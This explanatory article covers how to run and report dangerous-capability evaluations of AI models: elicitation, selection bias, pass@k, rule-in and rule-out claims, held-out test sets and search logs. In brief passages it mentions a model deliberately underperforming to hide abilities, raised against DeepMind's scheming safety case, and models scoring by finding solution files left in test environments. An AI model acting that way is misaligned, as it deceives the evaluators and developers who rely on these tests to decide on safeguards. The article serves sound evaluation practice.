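# Reporting dangerous-capability evaluations when tasks and elicitation were chosen during testing

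## What a success rate measures and how choices made during testing change it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a defended computer network or coaching a novice through making a weapon. Developers run these tests on their own models, usually before release, and publish the results in a model report, or system card. Governments run them too. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested a model named Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, includes a chart of success rates at turning known software flaws into working attacks, with 95% confidence intervals.

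AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes several kinds of evaluation: question sets graded by software, longer tasks in which a model acts by itself on a computer, "red-teaming" (specialists probing the model by hand), and studies that compare people working with and without the model's help. Much of this is reported as a success rate, the share of attempts that worked. The field has few settled practices for producing or reporting that number. NIST's January 2026 draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

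People act on success rates, usually through a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, described in advance, that obliges the developer to take precautions. OpenAI's safety policy sets a Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets it by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a goal. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded from benchmarks and expert-led tests that its GPT-6 Astra model met this threshold. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Two months later, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, a more specialised model got the same rating and went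 only to vetted customers.

That threshold does not specify a percentage, so somebody has to decide what a score on a particular set of tasks implies about "many hardened real-world critical systems". AISI says its longer-term ambition is to define in advance which results would count as crossing each threshold.

### One task, from prompt to score

AISI's hardest cyber test to date is a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI published the first results from it in December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The model starts on a machine that has security-testing tools and a connection to the network, but it has no login credentials. Its prompt gives only an objective. That objective is to take administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password (Help Net Security,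 *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

A language model only produces text, so it needs software, called a scaffold, to act on a computer. The scaffold runs the model's commands, returns the output so the model can decide what to try next, and helps it keep track of a long job. One attempt, from start to stop, is called a run. A run counts as a success if the model recovers the password data and as a failure otherwise, however close the model came. Smaller tests work the same way. Each task in *Cybench* (2024), a public collection of hacking exercises, has a description, some starter files and an evaluator that awards a 1 when the model submits the right "flag", a unique string hidden in the target system.

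Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs at Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The reported time depends on which run is chosen. Help Net Security gives the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra as 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens (a token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of one) and $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, perhaps from the fastest run.

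A score of 12 out of 12 depends on the test setup as well as the model. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to help with attacks, and it ran the test without internet access. Changing either condition might change the score. Strictly speaking, the score belongs to a configuration, which is the exact combination of model version, safeguards, prompt, tools, scaffold, sampling settings (which control how random the model's output is) and budget. The score also depends on the task. Zero Energy had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant them to work their way towards.

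The token budget, which is the most text a model may read and write in one run, is the easiest part of a configuration to overlook. For 70 narrower cyber tasks, AISI reports average success rates given five attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run at Zero Energy used about 29 times that limit. If AISI had applied the same limit there, at least half of the twelve successes would have been failures, unless the model had found a far shorter route.

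Elicitation is the work of getting a trained model to perform as well as it can. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques ranging from simple ones, such as prompting the model to break a problem into parts or giving it access to a command line, to elaborate ones, such as having several copies of the model criticise one another's work. AISI cites research which found that such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. It also describes elicitation as "part science, part craft", with methods that often transfer poorly from one model or task to the next. An evaluator with a new model therefore has to search for the best configuration, using scores to guide the search.

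### Where evaluators adapt

An adaptive choice is a choice about the evaluation that someone makes after seeing some of its results. Careful planning does not remove such choices. Before AISI gets access to a model, it writes down its methods, its scoring rules and even the expected form of its headline statements. It leaves the final prompts, tool set-up and settings out of that plan because evaluators can't settle them until they have tried things on the model.

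Evaluators make adaptive choices about the tasks, the prompts and scaffolds, the compute and number of attempts, the scoring and exclusions, and how much effort goes into red-teaming.

OpenAI changed its test of Astra in response to a score. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known software flaws, and OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have been trained on material from the test. It sensibly responded by building a new set of tasks from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently.

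Evaluators change prompts and scaffolds most often. An evaluator reads the record of a failed run, sees that the model misread the instructions or refused to continue, rewrites the prompt and tries again. When the model keeps losing track of passwords it has already found, the evaluator adds a notes file to the scaffold. Evaluators also change the compute budget. If half the runs hit the token limit while still making progress, an evaluator will naturally double the limit or allow five attempts instead of the planned one.

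Decisions about scoring and exclusions also change the success rate. GPT-6 Astra's record at Zero Energy is 11 out of 11 because AISI excluded a twelfth run that an infrastructure fault had cut short. Counting that run as a failure would have lowered the rate to 92%. The exclusion seems right, since the fault had nothing to do with the model, but AISI had to make that judgement after the run had stopped.

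Testers also adapt on a larger scale, by deciding how much red-teaming a model gets. AISI describes a tiered system, still being piloted when it wrote, that starts with quick automated tests. A worrying result leads to slower work, up to several weeks of expert probing. A model with unremarkable automated scores gets fewer expert hours, so experts are less likely to find something the automated tests missed.

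### Why a fixed test would be worse

Changing tasks and elicitation during testing is not misconduct. An evaluation with every detail settled in advance would often be a less accurate measure of what a criminal could get out of the model, though it would look cleaner. A criminal rewords a refused request, repairs a crashed scaffold, and buys more tokens after running out. A test that allows for none of this measures what a person with no persistence could get out of the model, which is not what safety thresholds are based on.

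*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats elicitation as an experimental process, in which evaluators adjust the set-up repeatedly and document each change, the reason for it and its effect. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that includes the British and American institutes. The network accepts fixed prompts when the aim is to learn whether a particular prompt works better for one model than for another, but points out that a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what the model can do. Whatever the aim, the network wants the scoring criteria and graders to stay the same throughout.

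Deciding which failures to repair is difficult. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that benchmark scores mix the ability of interest with accidents of the test environment, so a model that could do the job may score low because of incidental failures. METR, a non-profit evaluator, recommended in its guide to testing autonomous models that evaluators correct easily fixable failures even during the final test. It acknowledged that the resulting estimate could be too low, because some fixable limitations never show up as a specific failure that an evaluator could notice, or too high, because an evaluator may excuse a failure that reflects the model's own limits.

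### Two opposite errors

Success rates vary by chance. The same configuration might solve five of twenty tasks on Monday and seven on Tuesday. If an evaluator tries ten prompts and reports the best score, that score partly reflects luck. The luck will not carry over to new tasks, so the score overstates how well the chosen prompt works. This is selection bias, the error that comes from choosing which result to report by its score, and it grows with the number of configurations tried and the noise in their scores. The evaluator may also have fitted the prompt to quirks of these particular tasks, which AISI warns can make elicitation overestimate a model.

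Stopping the search early has the opposite effect. If the eleventh prompt, or a scaffold that nobody built, would have doubled the score, the reported number understates the model's capability. This is called under-elicitation, which means that testing leaves the model performing below what a realistic user could obtain. The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as saying that its Zero Energy results "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling". A rate of 12 out of 12 cannot rise, so the floor must refer to what the models could do against harder targets or in less time.

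The two errors do not cancel out, because a score of 30% can be too high as an estimate of how well the tested configuration performs and still too low as an estimate of what the model can do. Trying more configurations reduces the second error but increases the first, unless the evaluator retests the best configuration on tasks not used in the search.

Incentives partly explain which error people make. A developer who wants to release a model has reason to prefer a low success rate, because a finding above the threshold brings delays, extra safeguards and restricted sales. The easiest way to avoid such a finding is to stop testing while the score is still comfortably below the threshold. Published policies leave room for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, gives one framework half marks on this point because the developer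 promised elicitation that would avoid underestimating its models but did not tie the amount of effort to what actual attackers would put in. Developers also have a reason to report high capability, since it helps sell their models. OpenAI announced its cyber model with a count of the previously unknown Firefox flaws its researchers had found with it, and it gave two of its own products the Critical rating.

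Missing a dangerous capability is worse for an outside evaluator than raising a false alarm, and a striking result also gets an institute noticed. Both are reasons to keep the best score. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. An evaluator who wants the highest defensible score may therefore run out of time before finding it.

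A critic who thinks a company is reckless would like the highest score anyone has obtained, while one who thinks AI is overhyped would like a failure. It is easy to produce a failure by asking an older model once, with no tools and its reasoning mode off. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that test language models in fields such as medicine and law. The median paper used a model well behind the best then available, by somewhat more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the abstracts nonetheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Of the full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. Gringras and Salahshoor do not allege bad faith, and these papers did not test dangerous capabilities, but a weak set-up can lead to the same sweeping claim that AI can't do something in dangerous-capability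 evaluations.

### Three readings of 30%

Suppose a model report gives a success rate of 30% (six of twenty hacking tasks), and the developer has said it will add safeguards if the rate reaches 50%.

If the evaluators chose the prompt, scaffold, token budget and scoring rules while working on other tasks, and then ran these twenty once each, 30% is a fair estimate of this configuration's success rate on tasks of this kind. The estimate is rough because there are only twenty tasks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 54%.

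Or the evaluators may have tried ten prompts on the same twenty tasks and reported the best score. If each prompt had a true success rate of 20% and the scores varied independently, there would be about an 89% chance that at least one prompt scored 30% or higher. The reported figure could easily come from a prompt with which the model will solve one new task in five.

Or the testers ran their standard set-up, got a success rate of 30%, and stopped there because it was well below 50%. Of the fourteen failed runs, nine had hit the token limit with the attack still under way. If a larger token budget would have turned five of those nine into successes, the rate would have been 55%, and the developer would have had to put the safeguards in place.

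## Stating the claim that the result is meant to support

A hospital that runs old, unpatched software might look up a new model's success rate to find out whether the model can break into systems like its own at all, while an insurer that covers a thousand such hospitals might use the same rate to estimate how often an attack would work. At least one of them will probably misread the rate unless the developer explains what it concludes from it.

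*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats validity as a property of the conclusion drawn from a machine-learning benchmark score, rather than of the test. On this view, an evaluator states a specific conclusion, gathers evidence for and against the conditions it depends on, and narrows it where the evidence is weak. "Two people with computing degrees and $15,000 could use this model to take over a small company's network" is specific enough to test this way, whereas "The model is dangerous at hacking" is too vague. The specific claim also helps determine the target, the budget and how clever the prompts may be. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), who evaluate models for cybersecurity risks, similarly begin with threat modelling, working out who might attack and how, then design the evaluation around that.

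### Four quantities with one name

In a hypothetical test of twenty hacking tasks, evaluators try four configurations and run each one five times on every task, for 100 runs per configuration.

| Configuration | Successful runs (of 100) | Tasks solved at least once (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| A: the set-up planned before testing | 12 | 5 |
| B: A with a reworded prompt | 15 | 6 |
| C: B with a notes file added to the scaffold | 30 | 10 |
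| D: several copies of the model criticising one another's work | 18 | 8 |

The hardest task is to take over a replica of a small company's network. Configuration D managed it once, and the others never did.

The probability that configuration c succeeds in one run at task t is p(c, t). For a fixed configuration, the mean M(c) is the average of p(c, t) over the tasks. The evaluators chose configuration A before they saw any results, and they estimate M(A) at 12%. That is how often this exact set-up should succeed in one run at a new task of the same kind.

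Evaluators who have searched for a better set-up usually report M(c\*), the mean for the highest-scoring configuration they found. Here c\* is C, with 30%. METR recommends using the highest-performing version. The figure estimates how often someone would succeed after making a similar search and keeping the best configuration. Selection bias probably makes it a little too high.

An attacker who can try again cares more about pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds. For a set of tasks, it is the average of 1 − (1 − p(c, t))^k over the tasks. Configuration C solved ten of the twenty tasks at least once in five runs, so its pass@5 is 50% (evaluators with more than k runs per task can use a standard estimator). This is the share of such tasks that an attacker could solve if they can make five attempts at each and tell which attempt worked.

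The mean alone does not determine pass@k. If C had a 30% chance at every task, it would solve about 83% of them within five attempts. Suppose instead that it succeeded always at four tasks, never at ten, and sometimes at the other six. More attempts at the ten would have helped only if C had a small chance of solving them that five runs were too few to reveal.

The last quantity is existence, E, which is 1 if at least one run by any configuration succeeded at the task of interest and 0 otherwise. For the replica network, E is 1 because one run succeeded. This answers the hospital's question of whether the model can do such a thing in any set-up.

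The developer could therefore truthfully report 12%, 30% or 50% from the same 400 runs, or announce that the model can take over a company's network. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that the choice between a mean and pass@k changes what an evaluation measures. It suggests using mean accuracy to measure typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk.

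Real reports have mixed up such quantities. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal for four of 328 prompts. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but it counted prompts, so a reader can't recover the share of responses that were harmful, which is what users would experience.

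### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

A rule-in claim is a claim that the model has a capability. One verified success proves it, however long the search took. If the model took over the replica network under configuration D, it has that capability, whether D was the fourth configuration the evaluators tried or the four-hundredth. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) call such a demonstration a lower bound on what the model can do.

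Evaluators need to verify successes more carefully as the search gets longer. If the scoring software wrongly passes one run in 200, there is about an 87% chance of at least one false success over 400 runs. Models also score without solving the task, for instance by finding a solution file left in the test environment. An evaluator who rests a claim on one run should read the whole record of that run and try to reproduce it.

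Even a genuine success is weak evidence of how often, or how cheaply, the model would succeed. D succeeded in one of its five runs at the replica network, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%. That range doesn't account for the evaluators having singled D out because it succeeded. At $100 a run, an attacker using D might spend anywhere from about $140 to nearly $20,000 per success on average.

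For claims about frequency, one success can even be evidence of safety. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts meant to distinguish a model that responds harmfully 1% of the time from one that does so 0.5% of the time. A single harmful response favours the lower rate, since a model with the 1% rate would be expected to produce about five. No harmful responses would favour the lower rate even more strongly. A single success can show that a model is able to do something, but a developer who reports one shouldn't let readers take it for a rate.

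A rule-out claim is a claim that the model lacks a capability or falls short of a stated threshold. It depends on how well the evaluators searched for the capability, because under-elicitation can make a capable model fail. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024, in which GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of a class of memory flaws on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. A new scaffold from a project called Naptime raised the same model's score to 71% with a single attempt and 100% with several. The rise from 5% to 71% came from a better configuration, and the rest came from counting success over several attempts instead of one. Anyone who had ruled out the capability based on the 5% score would have been wrong about the model, even though the score was measured correctly.

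Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations based on observed behaviour can't establish upper bounds on capability, because no method shows that elicitation has reached its limit. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises a related objection to Google DeepMind's claim, based on test results, that a model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme, or secretly pursue its own aims. Those abilities included basic awareness of its own situation and a high level of stealth. The reviewers replied that the awareness tests were narrow, that the stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested, and that DeepMind hadn't proved that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming.

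That last objection is hard to answer when the worry is what a model might do by itself, but it is weaker for misuse by people, because a person has to elicit the capability before using it.

### Whose effort the test stands for

To rule out misuse, evaluators need only search for a model's capabilities better than the attackers they are worried about, rather than find everything it could do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that outsearching attackers is possible in principle, though they think the evaluations of 2024 fell short. They expect evaluators to outdo amateurs but perhaps not states, whose abilities are largely secret.

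This makes the threat actor part of the claim. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in their technical skill to apply elicitation techniques, their subject knowledge to write good prompts and judge the answers, and their computing power. A useful description of the actor also covers time and access to the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for model reports, describes a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make one of the pathogens subject to the strictest American controls.

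An attacker's access to the model may matter more than their budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run at the Zero Energy range cost $168, so $15,000 would pay for 89 runs. But AISI obtained its result with the safeguards disabled, so the result applies directly only to someone who has stolen the model, works for the developer or has found a way around the safeguards. An ordinary customer with the same $15,000 might get only refusals. Access also determines which techniques belong in the test. METR argues that if someone might steal the model or the developer might publish it, evaluators should consider fine-tuning it (training it further), because an attacker could do that too.

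If an evaluation takes more effort than the actor in the claim could manage, its result applies to some other actor. Suppose again that each run in the invented test costs $100. The whole search then cost $40,000, and a group with $15,000 could not have paid for it. The same group could easily afford to use D if someone had published it. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether the imagined attacker starts from scratch or from what is already on the internet, and state that in the claim.

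Evaluators disagree about whether to match an actor's effort or push as hard as they can. METR's procedure is meant to measure the capabilities that someone could plausibly reach by improving the model after training, without doing all of that work during the test. Pushing harder is the safer choice for a rule-out claim. If a well-funded team of experts can't get the model to break into a network, two graduates with $15,000 are unlikely to manage it, unless they know something the experts don't or can wait for better tools. But if the experts succeed with $1 million, they have ruled the capability in only for well-funded attackers and learned little about the graduates. A low-budget test is more useful for ruling a capability in. If a student with an ordinary account succeeds, nearly anyone could, but a failure rules the capability out for hardly anyone.

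### Deciding in advance what would count

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which score ranges would rule a capability in or out, and whether they set those ranges before or after running the test. In their example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test would be strong evidence against expert-level skill at troubleshooting laboratory work. Science undergraduates score 60%, and the test is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A higher score would be only minor evidence of the skill and would lead to further testing.

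This rule sensibly treats the two outcomes differently, but it relies on decent elicitation. A capable model might score 55% because the scoring software couldn't parse the format of its answers. Evaluators could also stop searching once the score is low enough, so they need to fix the amount of search, or at least a minimum, in advance.

The invented test shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose the developer had promised new safeguards if "the success rate" reached 50%. After testing, it can report C's mean of 30% and add no safeguards, while a critic can cite C's pass@5 of 50% and accuse it of breaking its promise. Both readings of the promise are honest. If the developer had set no threshold at all, it would have even more freedom, and could compare the model with professional hackers instead of students or decide that the replica network was unrealistic after all. Each choice might be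 defensible, but the developer would be choosing after it knew which option would let it release the model.

Public commitments still allow much of this freedom. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve companies it reviewed below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. According to the review, explicit tolerances are valuable partly because they let outsiders see when a company weakens them.

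Some thresholds are hard to justify even in advance. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that choosing capabilities and thresholds is a core difficulty for any argument that a model is safe because it lacks an ability. Kaur offers a way to decide at least how much evidence to demand, based on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If releasing a dangerous model would be a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the evaluator initially thinks the model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, a clean result must shift the odds toward safety by a factor of 100 before release makes sense. People can debate how bad each mistake would be before anyone has seen a score. Where nobody can defend a threshold, *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) advises against using the score to create one.

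Evaluators often don't know exactly what they are claiming until they have worked with the tasks, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* accepts that researchers often need several passes to reach a precise claim. This is a reason to revise the claim during development and keep a dated record of the revisions, but it doesn't justify revising the claim after the final score. The international network recommends that evaluators draft and approve the report of results before they start setting up the model for testing, which quickly exposes a vague claim.

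The plan should also allow for an inconclusive result. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) suggests asking, in that case, whether the same action would be justified under each of the remaining possibilities. A safeguard that requires few resources would often be justified under all of them.

Before the first run of the invented test, the evaluators might have written the following. The claim concerns two people with computing degrees, $15,000, three months, knowledge of published techniques and a copy of the model without safeguards. One verified success at the replica network rules the capability in if the runs at that task cost less than $15,000. Failure rules it out only if the evaluators have spent the full $15,000 on that task, using the best configuration they could find on other tasks. After any other result, the safeguards stay on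 and testing continues. In the test, the evaluators spent $2,000 on twenty runs at the replica network across the four configurations. Under these rules, they would have ruled the capability in once they had verified configuration D's single success, and the choice between 12%, 30% and 50% would have made no difference.

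## Separating development from testing and recording what was tried

In the invented test of twenty hacking tasks, the evaluators searched for a better configuration and measured it on the same tasks. Configuration C scored 30%, and nobody can tell from that number how much of the score C would keep on tasks the evaluators had never worked with. They could have found out by searching on one set of tasks and measuring on another, which takes five steps:

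1. Before anyone starts work on the model, divide the tasks into a development set, on which evaluators may try anything, and a held-out test set, which the people doing the elicitation don't look at.
2. Improve the prompts, scaffold and settings on the development set, up to a stopping point chosen in advance.
3. Freeze the configuration.
4. Run it on the held-out test set.
5. Report both the development score and the test score.

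The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls failure to separate the data "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into three sets where possible. Evaluators first experiment by hand with an exploratory set of two to five tasks. They then compare prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final evaluation. No task may belong to more than one set. With 60 tasks, that could mean 3 for exploring, 42 for tuning and 15 for the final evaluation.

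Fifteen tasks are a small sample for a safety decision. If the frozen configuration solves five of them in one run each, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 62%, which is too wide to be much help to a developer whose threshold is 50%. Ten successes in thirty tasks would narrow it to about 17% to 53%. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, and evaluators with few tasks who need to compare a rate with a threshold have good reason to keep more than 30% for the test.

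The development and test sets should be about equally hard, so it makes sense to group the tasks by difficulty and split each group at random. Related tasks should stay in the same set. If two tasks involve the same flawed software and one goes into each set, the evaluators will learn about that software during development, and the test score will partly measure what they learned. AISI's 2025 elicitation protocol, a checklist for its own researchers, covers both differences between the two sets and leakage from one to the other.

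The frozen configuration has to include the company hosting the model as well as the evaluators' own code. The network warns that companies hosting the same model can deliver materially different capabilities, for instance because one of them has compressed the model to save money. If the evaluators improve the prompt after seeing the test score, their test set has become a development set, and they need new tasks for a new test.

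Evaluators need a held-out set to support claims about success rates or to rule a capability out. A verified success during development is enough to prove that the model can do something at all.

### What a gap between the scores shows

Suppose the evaluators treat their twenty tasks as a development set and have another twenty that nobody has looked at. They freeze configuration C and run it five times on each new task. It scores 22%, eight points below its development score.

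Part of the drop may come from selection bias in the development score. C's notes file may also suit some quirk of the development tasks. Or the new tasks may be harder.

Running configuration A on the new tasks helps to separate these explanations. The evaluators planned A before testing, so they neither chose it for its score nor adapted it to the development tasks. If A goes from 12% to 11%, the new tasks are probably about as hard as the old ones, and selection or overfitting becomes the more likely explanation for C's loss. If A falls from 12% to 4%, harder tasks could explain most of C's loss. Similarly, METR recommends that evaluators who suspect overfitting run an agent less closely fitted to the development set. If that agent does better on the test set, the closer fitting has hurt performance. METR also suggests comparing the kinds of failure. There is more reason to suspect overfitting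 when a configuration loses track of passwords in development but misreads its instructions in the test than when it makes the same mistakes slightly more often.

The gap can also be pure chance. Configuration C solved half of the development tasks at least once and the other half never, so its success rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of roughly 35 percentage points. The difference between two sets of twenty tasks then has a standard error of about 0.35 × √(2/20) = 0.11, or 11 points. An eight-point gap is therefore unsurprising, and even a twenty-point gap could be due to chance. With so few tasks, the test score is still free of selection bias, but the gap is a poor measure of the bias in the development score.

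The development score is also worth reporting because attackers can fit a configuration to their target too. A criminal who wants to get into one particular hospital can spend weeks adjusting prompts and tools to that hospital's network, and won't care whether they work anywhere else. The development score is closer to what this criminal could achieve, although it includes some luck. The test score better describes what someone could achieve by using a general-purpose tool against many targets.

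### When to stop searching

METR's 2024 guidelines were an early statement of this procedure, using a "dev suite" for elicitation and a separate test suite. Evaluators first do basic fine-tuning so that the model follows instructions and uses its tools, and they give it the best scaffold they have. They then sort the remaining failures by how easily more work would fix them.

METR calls a failure spurious if it has an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. Examples are a bug that cuts off the task instructions and a refusal on ethical grounds. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Tradeoffs fall between these, because they have an easy fix for the task at hand, but that fix could cause trouble on other tasks. For example, a model that runs out of tokens because it checks every step needs to work faster on that task,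 but might need the careful checking to succeed on another.

Evaluators may stop improving the configuration once they have fixed every spurious failure on the development set and addressed all the major types of failure. If new types keep appearing as they fix the old ones, addressing the top five causes is enough.

This rule depends on why the model fails, regardless of its score. A developer whose model scores comfortably below a threshold still can't stop if nobody has tried to fix the third most important cause of failure. The rule's weakness is that evaluators decide what counts as one cause. "Poor planning" could be a single type of failure or six, and METR asks only for a good-faith effort to fix the real ones. METR therefore suggests that a third party read the transcripts of the test runs. The reviewer would check that every failure has an explanation and that the evaluators had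 an acceptable reason for leaving it unfixed, for example that it never appeared in development or that they tried to fix it and couldn't.

METR also wants evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to do so. A declaration that another team can test is more useful than an assurance that everyone worked hard.

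METR had not yet run a full evaluation with this method or confirmed by experiment that the types of failure behave as it assumed, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". Five causes may also be more or fewer than needed.

AISI's protocol starts with experimental design, in which researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They then fix egregious failures and try every prompting technique that could improve performance. Trying every technique is a more demanding standard than METR's top five, but it is harder to check because researchers could always try another prompt.

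### What to write down

A test score from a frozen configuration can stand without the history of the search behind it. A rule-out claim can't, because its strength depends on how hard the evaluators looked, and an outsider can judge that only from their records. The most useful record is a log with a row for every configuration they tried. For the invented test it might look like this:

| Configuration | Date | Tasks it saw | Score | Decision and reason | Who decided |
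|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: planned set-up | 2 March | All 20 development tasks | 12% | Kept as the baseline | Lead evaluator |
| B: A with a reworded prompt | 4 March | Same 20 | 15% | Dropped; C builds on it and does better | Lead evaluator |
| C: B with a notes file | 9 March | Same 20 | 30% | Frozen for the test; highest mean | Whole team |
| D: several copies criticising one another | 11 March | Same 20 | 18% | Dropped; lower mean than C. Only configuration to take over the replica network | Whole team |

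If the evaluators had left out the last row, nobody else would know that the model had taken over a company network. They had a good reason to drop D, since they were looking for the highest mean, but D produced the most alarming result of the test.

Each row should be backed by enough detail for someone else to repeat the runs. The network recommends keeping full transcripts, including those of any model that graded the answers, and labelling each run as debugging, development or final test. Evaluation software can do most of this automatically, but people have to add the reasons and the names. The log should also include informal attempts. An entry such as "About forty prompts tried by hand on three exploratory tasks, no scores kept" is acceptable, because it shows roughly how much searching was done.

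AISI has its researchers report negative results as well as positive ones to their colleagues, so that nobody repeats a failed experiment. Outsiders also need the negative results, because when a developer argues that a capability is out of reach, the failed attempts are most of its evidence.

People should write down their reasons for trying an alternative when they try it, because the reasons vary and are hard to reconstruct later. For *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured*, Liu, Althoff and Heer (2020) interviewed the researchers behind nine published studies, mostly about human–computer interaction, after reading their papers and analysis scripts. They found 44 instances of a researcher running an alternative analysis. In 45% of these, the researcher was looking for a more desirable result, and in 30%, the original plan had turned out to be wrong or unworkable.

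They also found 52 instances in which researchers left an analysis out of the paper. In 29% of these, the researchers wanted to show only the desired results. In 31% they had come to think the omitted analysis was incorrect, in another 31% they gave way to social pressures or worried about how to communicate the finding, and in 10% the omitted result was much the same as the published one. One interviewee, a second author, said that many decisions about the manuscript went against their wishes, which is a good reason to record who made the decisions.

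A sample of nine volunteers, most of them junior, can't show how common these practices are, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that it does. The interviewees were also describing their own conduct from memory and may have left out the worst of it. Still, the interviews illustrate why unexplained omissions are hard to interpret. Most of the omissions had reasons other than a wish for better results, but a reader of the finished paper couldn't tell whether an analysis was dropped because it was wrong or because it was inconvenient.

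The interviewees often didn't notice that they were making a choice, especially when preparing data or choosing a significance test. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the number of alternatives at each step, the median study had 1,632 possible paths through its analysis. Similarly, an evaluator might not notice that they are choosing a time limit for each command, or how much of a long output the scaffold shows the model. A log will omit choices that nobody noticed, so it is worth saving the complete code and settings of every run for someone else to inspect.

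### A plan that can change

A log is more informative when readers can compare it with a plan that the evaluators wrote and dated before they started. Although the evaluators can't know in advance which prompt will work best, they can specify how much money and time to spend searching for it, when to stop, whether to pick the configuration with the highest mean or the highest pass@5, how many test runs to make, and how to score them.

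In medicine, *The adaptive designs CONSORT extension (ACE) statement* (Dimairo, Pallmann and colleagues, 2020) extends CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, to cover adaptive designs. It defines these as designs with pre-planned opportunities to modify a trial, using data it has already produced, without compromising its validity. One of its examples is the DAWN trial of thrombectomy, a procedure for removing blood clots, which was planned to enrol between 150 and 500 patients. At set points, the researchers could stop the trial or restrict it to patients with less tissue damage, using a calculation they had specified beforehand.

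Dimairo and colleagues ask authors to describe the adaptations they planned, the criteria that would trigger each one and whether those criteria were binding. They also ask for the planned and actual dates of each interim look at the data, the results seen and the adaptations made in response. They want important unplanned changes listed separately, with reasons. Their guideline describes such changes as common and doesn't forbid them.

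The plan has to be specific to be useful. In 15 of 35 submissions to regulators, applicants had to provide clarification because they had not described how they would reassess the sample size. An evaluator who writes "we may adjust the elicitation as needed" has made the same mistake. It would be better to plan to double the token budget once if more than a quarter of development runs hit the limit while still making progress.

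Evaluators sometimes have to change the plan, for example when the company hosting the model withdraws the planned version a week before the test. They then add an amendment giving the date, the change, the reason and the results they had seen by then. The record of results seen matters most, because an amendment made before anyone has seen a test score can't be a reaction to that score. If the evaluators change the configuration after seeing a score, they can still run the new configuration, but they should report the original result beside the new result and label the new one as exploratory.

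METR (2026) recorded a change of this kind when it revised its time horizons, which estimate the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. It had moved to a new set of tasks and to Inspect, open-source evaluation software developed by AISI. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier results, explaining, for example, that some of the others were no longer publicly available and that some old ones would have needed significant changes to the scaffold. Readers can judge whether the omissions matter because METR reported which models it left out and why. The new estimates generally fell within the earlier confidence intervals.

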